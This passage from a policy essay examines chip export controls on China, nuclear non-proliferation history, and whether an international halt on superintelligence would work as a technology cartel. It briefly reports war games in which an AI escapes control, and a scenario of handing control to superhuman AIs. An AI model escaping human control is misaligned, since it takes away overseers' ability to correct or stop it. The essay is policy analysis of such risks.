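| 2021 | $29.6 billion | $73.0 billion | 9.7 billion yuan | 60% |
| 2022 | $28.3 billion | $79.3 billion | 14.7 billion yuan | 52% |
| 2023 | $36.6 billion | $69.7 billion | 22.1 billion yuan | 50% |
| 2024 | $49.6 billion | $67.5 billion | 29.8 billion yuan | 35% |

Chinese spending on chipmaking tools rose by 75% in the two years after the US export controls, while spending elsewhere fell by 15%. The controls probably caused a good part of the rise, because Chinese factories rushed to buy foreign tools before Washington banned more of them. But a slump in the memory business also held down spending in other countries, so the comparison exaggerates the effect. Most of the new Chinese capacity makes older kinds of chip.

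Naura was growing by 50 to 60% a year before October 2022, and its growth did not speed up afterwards.

Beijing was planning for self-sufficiency in chips well before the October 2022 controls. In 2014 it published a national plan for the chip industry and set up a state investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, with 139 billion yuan. Its Made in China 2025 programme then aimed to meet 70% of the country's chip needs at home by 2025. The Big Fund raised another 204 billion yuan in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024. Each new round was larger than the one before and came five years after it, so the schedule shows no clear effect of the controls.

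Earlier American pressure may have mattered more. In April 2018 Washington barred American companies from supplying the telecoms firm ZTE, and within weeks ZTE had stopped most of its operations. A year later Huawei set up a fund to buy stakes in Chinese chip suppliers, about three weeks before the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist. Chinese companies that had preferred foreign parts now had a commercial reason to want Chinese suppliers, as their government had since 2014. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were now requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for any new capacity from Chinese firms.

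Studies that compare restricted firms or fields with others mostly find a slowdown, at least in patents. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compared patent applications in restricted and unrestricted fields before and after the American restrictions. American applicants filed 12 to 40% fewer patents in China in the restricted fields. Filings by Chinese applicants at home did not fall significantly, but Chinese firms filed less abroad, perhaps because they expected to sell less in the United States. A World Bank working paper by Yu Cao and three colleagues found that Chinese firms under American restrictions produced fewer and weaker patents, mainly because they worked less with American inventors.

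Patents are an imperfect measure, since companies often keep their best manufacturing methods secret, and firms under sanctions have more reason to. Patents also can't show how much China would now lose without American research. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) matched the scientific phrases in 6.7 million Chinese patents to the countries whose researchers had published those phrases, and found that the patents relied increasingly on China's own science. That trend is long-running and spans the whole economy, and China's enormous spending on universities would explain much of it even without export controls.

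AI models are even harder to study this way. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) counts how often programmers copied projects on GitHub, a code-sharing website, in the weeks around four American measures, including the October 2022 controls, and compares projects on large language models with other projects. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after those controls, and interest in language models surged worldwide. A jump in copying that winter would therefore be weak evidence that the controls had an effect.

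Epoch AI found in early 2025 that the computing power behind the leading Chinese language models had grown about threefold a year since late 2021, compared with fivefold for models elsewhere. The gap is consistent with a chip shortage, but it opened before the October 2022 export controls.

Controls may also have pushed Chinese developers to use computing power and memory more efficiently. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, the China analyst Kyle Chan described a design by Moonshot that greatly cuts the computing and memory needed for very long documents. Alibaba has made its models smaller by storing their numbers less precisely, though some research finds that doing this too aggressively makes models worse. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules, and rewrote low-level software to get around the chip's slower connections.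 *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article arguing that the controls may be accelerating Chinese progress. However, American companies also want cheaper training, and many of their methods are similar. Better methods also bring greater benefits to developers with more chips.

People in the industry disagree about the chip controls in ways that match their interests. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which had lost billions in sales, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had given Chinese competitors the spirit and government support to move faster. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had said in March that "where there is blockade, there is breakthrough". But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had to find the chips, said in a 2024 interview that the problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. Moonshot likewise worried that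 its releases would slow down without foreign computing power.

Export controls seem to have slowed China's training of frontier models, for which developers have needed foreign chips. They more plausibly sped up its progress in chipmaking tools and memory, where Chinese suppliers gained customers. Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch of CSIS warn that Chinese firms are removing American parts from their designs, which would make the controls less effective over time. If that continues, a coalition that starts in 2028 would have less to withhold than one that started in 2024.

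### Nuclear programmes under pressure

Governments have used sanctions, sabotage and bombs against nuclear programmes for fifty years, so there are more cases to learn from, though historians disagree about nearly all of them.

Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor in Iraq, in June 1981, before it had started up. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who used Iraqi sources, argues that the strike helped to create the weapons programme it was meant to prevent. Before the raid, Iraq's leaders had not firmly committed to building a bomb, and the reactor would have been a poor source of plutonium because French technicians and international inspectors would have been on site. Three months after the raid, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention, and Jafar then led a secret programme to enrich uranium. Khidhir Hamza, a scientist who defected, said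 the programme's staff grew from 400 to 7,000, though some of his other claims about Iraqi weapons turned out to be false.

Defenders of the raid answer that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, and that the reactor might have given it one sooner. The raid may have strengthened Iraq's determination while removing its quickest route to a bomb. It also led Iraq to hide the work. International inspectors visited throughout the 1980s but missed most of the programme, and its size became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

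Pakistan decided to build a bomb in 1972, after losing a war with India, and India's test in 1974 made it more determined. Under American pressure, France withdrew in 1978 from a deal to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium. The loss mattered less because Abdul Qadeer Khan was already building centrifuges to enrich uranium. The United States cut off aid in 1979 but resumed it on a larger scale in 1981, because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Feroz Hassan Khan, a Pakistani general who wrote a history of the programme, thinks foreign obstacles made his country more determined, though sceptics can reply that the threat from India was already enough motivation.

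A bargain with North Korea worked for a while. In 1994 the country agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. In 2002 the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the oil. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who visited North Korea's nuclear sites, argues that Washington should have kept the freeze and negotiated over the uranium, which was further from producing a bomb. Others conclude that a government that cheated on such a generous bargain would have built the weapon anyway. Both accounts fit the facts, but the freeze kept the plutonium route closed for eight years, longer than anything the allies tried afterwards.

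Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003. Members of the Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq that spring, but Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock give more weight to sanctions combined with a believable promise to lift them. Libya had offered to discuss its weapons as early as 1999, when it had good reason to want foreign investment in its oil fields. It also had little to give up, since much of its centrifuge equipment was still in crates.

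The political scientist Nicholas Miller found that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible, American sanctions had deterred states from starting nuclear programmes but had failed to stop programmes already under way. Most of the deterred states needed American protection or trade. This suggests that pressure might keep Brazil or the Gulf states from starting superintelligence projects while doing much less to stop China's.

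### An offer the rival can believe

Most of those governments faced demands to give up something that the countries pressing them intended to keep. Members of a halt would accept the same limits they asked of others, which might change how a rival reads the pressure. China would still have good grounds for suspicion, because Washington has said for years that it wants to stay ahead. In September 2022, three weeks before the chip controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most important technologies. Anthropic still defends the controls on similar grounds, saying that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. If a restriction is meant to preserve a lead, China could not end it by agreeing to anything.

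Scher and colleagues propose a halt that both the United States and China would accept, with chips available to everyone who complies. A rival that believed this offer would have less need for its own chip industry, but one that saw it as a continuation of the old chip controls would keep building its own.

The earlier joining rule shows how much belief the rival would need. In that invented example, the founders threatened to restart their programmes, and the rival weighed 240 units of trade and chips and 100 units of avoided risk against 190 units of cost. Suppose it thinks there is only a chance q that the coalition will keep supplying it after it joins. It will then sign only if

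240q + 100 > 190

so q must be above 37.5%. If its own factories halve the value of what the coalition can withhold, q must be above 75%. Once that value falls below 90 units, the rival will not sign even if it trusts the coalition completely. The coalition therefore has to establish trust before pressure has made the rival self-sufficient.

American promises of this kind have a mixed record. A 1974 law denied the Soviet Union normal trade terms until it let its citizens emigrate freely. Russia allowed free emigration after 1991, and presidents waived the restriction each year, but Congress did not repeal it for Russia until 2012 and passed new sanctions in the same bill. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan again in 1990 and then refused to deliver 28 fighter planes that Pakistan paid for. Libya's Muammar Gaddafi was overthrown and killed in 2011 after NATO joined a war against him,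 and North Korea's government said publicly that Libya had been tricked into disarming. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran while Iran was complying with it, according to international inspectors.

When Washington let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders found this insulting, and officials began discouraging companies from buying the chip.

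A coalition could make its offer more credible by writing into law that restrictions on a country end automatically once inspectors confirm that it has stopped. The body that decides this could include the country's own inspectors. Delivering chips in instalments as the country met each condition would let both sides test the bargain at little risk. The founders would give the strongest evidence of good faith by stopping their own frontier training first, though they would also lose their lead.

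Even a well-designed deal might not last. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* notes that the AI Futures Project itself gives the agreement in Plan A a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously damaged within ten years. Friedman adds that Beijing sees technological self-reliance as part of the regime's security. If so, China would keep building its own chip industry as insurance even after signing.

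Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, thinks the existing chip controls have probably made a deal less likely. In a July 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says that smuggling could leave even the Chinese government unsure where many of its chips are. If both governments then wanted a halt, China could not prove that it had declared everything, and Washington would suspect a secret project. He favours either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.

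But Kokotajlo also thinks China may want a deal once it realises that America's advantage in computing power will keep it behind. He says its leaders probably think time is on their side at the moment. Controls that kept the gap wide could then help the case for a halt. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that China's choice to race or hold back will depend partly on how hard Beijing thinks catching up would be. Neither view rests on much evidence about what Chinese leaders think. A speaker in a document from Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at a Beijing university, reports that experts in both countries have similar fears about where AI is heading, but those experts don't decide whether their governments sign a deal.

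### What happens after a refusal

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes four alternatives to Plan A. In one of them, Plan B, the United States fights China. China and Russia refuse the American terms, and the president forms a coalition with the remaining countries. He declares that no rival will be allowed to reach superintelligence first, and the government merges American AI development into a single programme under his control.

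The coalition then tries to slow China down. Hackers shut down Chinese data centres and ruin equipment in chip factories. The campaign grows into physical attacks, American data centres become targets too, and a blockade of Taiwan starts to look possible. By 2031 analysts expect China to reach superintelligence by the end of the year. The president can go to war, or he can try to stay ahead by handing control to AIs that are better than people at almost everything.

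The scenario's advice to him would be to reject both and look for a better plan. According to the scenario, even a well-run Plan B would be worse than either Plan A or the full shutdown it calls Plan S. Plan B would delay China by some tens of percent at best, and Beijing would not trust an American offer after the sabotage. If the government ran Plan B badly, it would become the uncontrolled race it was meant to prevent.

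In this story the talks fail before the fighting starts, and Kokotajlo blames the United States because it never lets China check American compliance, which China finds unacceptable. The coalition also uses the time it gains to keep developing AI and stay ahead. thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* sums up Plan B as sabotaging others to buy time, and SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040* describes it as fighting China with an American-led coalition. A coalition that had halted its own development and opened its data centres to Chinese inspectors would be offering China very different terms.

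The coalition could still end up on the same path. If China refused to join despite the pressure and kept training models, the members would watch it catch up over a couple of years. They would have fewer and fewer mild measures left to try before military force, which MIRI's draft treaty allows as a last resort. They would also have more reason to strike early than the president in Plan B, because they would have no growing lead to rely on.

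The best-known case of such sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them within months and later installed thousands more. According to American officials, Iranian hackers later attacked American banks and wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. Sabotage delayed Iran by perhaps a year or two at most. It did not start a war, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas China has several hundred.

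Plan A proposes agreeing on the sabotage in advance. Each country would put its new data centres where the other could destroy them without killing many people, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, or would fit its chips with a switch that the other side controls. If the deal broke down, both would lose the computing power they had added since signing. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Friedman objects that such exposed sites would tempt each side to seize or destroy the other's first, and that a false alarm could set this off. Nuclear deterrence works because each side can still strike back after an attack, but these data centres would give their owners no means of doing so.

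Kokotajlo reports that in about 100 war games his group has run, players representing the United States and China quite often agree to unplug their data centres together, although most games do not end this way. They usually agree after an AI has escaped control, when it is too late.

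## Is a Western-led halt coalition a technology cartel?

Governments invited to join the coalition will want to know who gains from stopping now, and the harshest answer is that a halt would preserve the lead of the states already ahead. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Under limits like those in MIRI's draft treaty, the largest existing models would stay in use, and no newcomer could lawfully train one to match them. Their owners could sell access for decades without facing a new competitor. The founding states would also decide when the halt ended, and therefore who was best placed to build superintelligence afterwards.

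The distribution of AI chips could become fixed in the same way. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's Executive Council cap the world's yearly output of AI chips, leaving room for replacements and "modest expansion for approved applications". The clause has no formula for dividing the new chips among countries, so a country that started with few could easily continue to have few.

The coalition could act as a technology cartel even if its founding governments sincerely fear superintelligence, because they could still prefer the safety rules that keep them ahead.

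### Who makes the complaint

Chinese officials and state media constantly make the cartel accusation against the American-led AI pacts of 2026, none of which is a halt. After ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, the Chinese science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, called them an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026). A day earlier, the same newspaper's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* had argued that a handful of countries should not hand out participation in AI governance as a privilege.

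Some of the complaints concern systems that a halt would need. In September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an American pilot project that checks the origin and custody of chips and minerals passing through Panama. Some media had called it part of a technology blockade. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that exclusive groupings would not help Latin America or the rest of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026).

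Guo was milder when asked about the American executives' calls to slow AI down. He agreed that countries must keep AI from getting out of control and said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing it (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)). He objected to who sets the rules, and a coalition could address that.

China has an interest in all this, since it runs a rival AI organization, WAICO, but governments with much less at stake have made similar points. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, says that 128 delegations raised AI at the UN this year, up from five delegations four years ago. At the Security Council, the Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part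 in writing.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, came closest to making the cartel charge. He told the Council that he took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". If a few states set the pace while restrictions held the others back, he said, a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of technological exclusion (Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026)). Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO, so Dar is not neutral either.

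*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects other statements from the same week. Barbados wanted rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa and the Democratic Republic of Congo linked their claims to the minerals they supply, which they too could withhold. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models. A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would restrict that right more than anything in the current pacts does.

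Better terms would not satisfy every critic, because governments that doubt the danger would see little reason to join even a perfectly fair halt. Nigeria's vice president refused to surrender his country's technological future "to paranoia". President Javier Milei of Argentina, who is no critic of American power, objected to giving some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create".

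However, some states that are behind in AI also want limits. Finland and Norway, which have no leading AI laboratory, launched an appeal that week for independent testing and common standards for frontier models. Jahangir and Hendrix report that 22 leaders supported it from the start.

### India and the supplier clubs

India has the longest experience of this kind of exclusion. After its 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Indian officials have complained about "technology denial" ever since. Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister in 1998, called the system "nuclear apartheid", a phrase that the Observer Research Foundation's *India's responsible nuclear exceptionalism towards effective export controls* still uses.

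The controls spread from reactors to computers and rockets. In the late 1980s the United States refused to sell India one Cray supercomputer and sold it a weaker one with conditions on its use. India then set up its own computing centre, which built a supercomputer by 1991. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on India's space agency for buying Russian rocket engines, under rules meant to stop the spread of missiles. Russia delivered engines but withheld the technology, and India did not fly its own version successfully until 2014, so the controls slowed its rockets far more than its computers.

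The nuclear suppliers had a real reason to act. Arms Control Association's *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* points out that India had used imports supplied for peaceful cooperation in its 1974 nuclear test. The Wilson Center describes how Henry Kissinger, then American secretary of state, authorized secret talks to create the group. Its founders included the Soviet Union, so it was not a Western club. Exporters were also competing harder to sell reactors, and a common rule kept any one of them from winning orders by setting looser conditions, much as a cartel keeps its members from cutting prices. A safety rule has to restrain its members in the same way, so outsiders cannot tell from that restraint alone whether a group is a cartel.

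*India's Participation in the NSG* (Biswas, 2015) reports that the Nuclear Suppliers Group replaced "membership" with "participation" in its public documents, partly so that outsiders would not see it as a club or cartel. The group's list of qualities to look for in a new participant included membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had not signed. The United States argued that these were factors to consider, not requirements. Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the UN's nuclear inspectors, replied that any flexibility should also extend to Pakistan and Israel.

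Even an outsider that had received special treatment from the Nuclear Suppliers Group could not count on its terms staying the same. The group exempted India from its main supply condition in 2008, then tightened its rules on enrichment technology in 2011. Members of the Indian parliament asked whether the change was aimed at India, and Krishna, then foreign minister, had to answer them in *Suo Moto Statement in Lok Sabha*.

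In 2010 the United States promised to support India's entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and three similar groups, which control exports of missiles, chemical and biological materials, and military and dual-use goods. India has since joined the other three. Its application to the nuclear group failed in June 2016, and its foreign ministry told the Associated Press (2016) that one country was raising procedural hurdles. The report leaves little doubt that the country was China, which now objects to exclusive groupings in AI.

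India signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026 (*India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, Outlook India, 2026). It seems to have objected more to being outside the clubs than to the clubs themselves. India is still cautious. Earlier in the year, after restrictions on Anthropic's models, it obtained an American assurance that its access to AI would continue (Seth, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*, 2026). Cromer (2026), in Just Security, finds that India is hedging against heavy reliance on American technology because Washington has moved away from fixed export rules.

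### Would a halt work like a cartel?

A cartel restricts output so that its members earn more, as OPEC does with oil quotas. An obvious reply to the charge is that a halt would stop its members' own most valuable work. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead in AI among the costs of their treaty. Most of the companies that supposedly benefit don't want a halt, and Amodei would accept a pause only if China joined it.

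But companies can also profit by agreeing not to innovate. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete in cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies might gain similarly, because much of their spending on new models goes to keeping up with one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns $30 billion a year after the cost of running its models and spends $25 billion on the next generation, leaving a profit of $5 billion. If a halt cut its development spending to $5 billion and customers kept paying the same prices, its profit would rise to $25 billion.

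AI companies probably could not keep prices high under a halt. Once the best commercial models stopped improving, their owners would have to compete on price with each other and with free open-weight models. Investors have also valued these companies on the expectation that they will build much more capable systems. A few years of higher profits would not make up for losing that prospect, which may be why the companies are not lobbying for a halt.

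The cartel charge fits chips better. Suppose makers sell five million chips at $30,000 each, and each costs $10,000 to make, for a profit of $100 billion. If the treaty capped output at three million and the price rose to $45,000, they would make $105 billion from fewer chips, and the poorest buyers would drop out first. Members could avoid this by auctioning the right to buy chips under the cap and spending the money on computing for newcomers. Without such a rule, the cap would raise makers' profits by limiting supply, as a cartel does, whatever its purpose.

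Defenders of allied plans also reply that membership is open and that members would share the benefits. O'Keefe would open Chips for Peace to most states that accept its rules and require the countries that gain most from AI to contribute to the rest. But he presents benefit-sharing as a way for the United States to compete with Chinese development aid, which will not reassure anyone who suspects a geopolitical motive.

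O'Keefe concedes that some in the Global South think similar nuclear programmes have fallen short. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) funds its nuclear inspections mainly from compulsory dues, but relies mostly on voluntary contributions for technical help to poorer countries. A halt could repeat this pattern by guaranteeing money for inspections but leaving the sharing of benefits voluntary. The coalition would also have less to share than under O'Keefe's plan, because its members would not be building better general-purpose models.

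### What an unequal bargain costs

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 is the best evidence of what happens when states join an arrangement that many consider unfair. It recognizes five nuclear powers, the states that had tested a bomb before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections. In exchange, the treaty protects members' right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

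Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty think the nuclear powers have not kept their side of it. The United States and Russia still own most of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. In 1995 the members made the treaty permanent, so the non-nuclear states could no longer use future renewals as leverage. In return they were promised a treaty banning all nuclear tests and work towards a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. The test ban is still not in force, and the Middle East zone has not been created. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 exemption for India, which is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, also annoyed states that had agreed to forgo nuclear weapons to get the same trade.

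The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members. France, China and Brazil all criticized it as discriminatory but eventually joined, France and China in 1992 and Brazil in 1998. Security, alliances and trade evidently mattered more to most governments than equal treatment.

The resentment affects what members will accept after joining. In 1997 the IAEA introduced a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Brazil and Egypt have refused it. Brazil argues that the nuclear powers should disarm before others accept more obligations, and Egypt points to Israel's undeclared weapons. Brazil also wants to keep its enrichment technology and submarine reactor private, so fairness is not its only reason. A halt would be more vulnerable to such refusals because inspectors would need access to every large data centre.

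Resentment could also keep a state out if it were close to indifferent. In the invented joining example, the chip-rich middle power joined with a balance of +2. If its voters disliked second-class status enough to lower the government's balance by 3, the balance would fall to −1 and the state would stay out. The coalition could then withhold 75 fewer units of trade and chips from the rival. A concession worth 3 units to the middle power would prevent this.

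A halt has one advantage over the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it would ban superintelligence for every member, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for all of its members. Members would still be unequal in what they already own and in their say over decisions.

### Four checks on a real scheme

These complaints suggest four questions to ask of any proposed coalition.

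One test is whether the limits bind members first and hardest. MIRI's draft does well because its training ban is the same for everyone, so the United States and China would give up the most. Its main flaw is that Article VII might give foreign inspectors less physical access to facilities that matter for national security, most of which would belong to the great powers. The allied chip plans do worse, since members could go on training frontier models under safety rules while outsiders lost their chips. Present American policy would fail outright. President Trump told the UN that, on AI, the United States would "encourage it, not rein it in" (Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)).

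Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement comes closest to fixing its entry terms in advance, because access would depend on an international agency's checks. MIRI's terms are fairly predictable for chips but not for chipmaking machines, which members could buy only with the Council's consent. O'Keefe has not settled whether autocracies could join.

**Do newcomers get votes, computing power and safe AI?** Under MIRI's draft, newcomers would get chips and monitored computing but no vote. Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states might later join the Council, and they defend a small one because it can act quickly. The treaty's technical body could permit very large training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, but either founder could veto the permission, so an Indian hospital project might depend on relations between India and China. O'Keefe suggests letting poorer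 countries help design the benefits and adopting procedures to restrain the most powerful members, though he does not say what those procedures would be.

**Are the inspectors independent?** Under MIRI's draft, a Brazilian company that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would have to show the technical body all its code and data and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. The Council would appoint the head of the technical body and could dismiss them. This might satisfy two rivals checking each other, but it gives Brazil no protection from either. Belfield would use an international agency for inspections. O'Keefe would combine an organization's own experts with reviews by other members, but expects the United States to use its intelligence and law enforcement as well.

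| Check | MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits bind members first and hardest | Mostly: same ban for all, but existing models stay and sensitive sites may get lighter access | No: members keep developing frontier AI under safety rules | No: members keep developing frontier AI under safety rules |
| Entry terms fixed in advance | For chips, but not for chipmaking machines | Not yet: democracies-only question open | Yes: pass the agency's checks |
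| Votes, computing power and safe AI for newcomers | Computing power, but no votes | Benefits promised; voting rules open | Chips; votes would depend on the agency's charter |
| Independent inspectors | No: American and Chinese approval needed | Partly | Yes, if the agency controls its own staff |

MIRI's draft is hardly a Western cartel, since China has a place on its Council, but a government in Brasília or Islamabad could fairly call it a club of two. An allied halt could pass the first check if the founders really stopped, but Beijing could still see it as a way to hold China down.

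Giving newcomers votes is risky if each of them can block changes. Biswas explains that the Nuclear Suppliers Group works by consensus, so one uncommitted member can block every update to the rules. A halt that had to tighten its limits quickly could not work by consensus. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model. Its 41 council seats rotate among regions, and when one member demands a surprise inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Similarly, a halt could let a minority tighten the limits for a short period but require a large majority, including newer members, to loosen them. This would prevent the founders from ending the halt on their own once they felt ready to race again.
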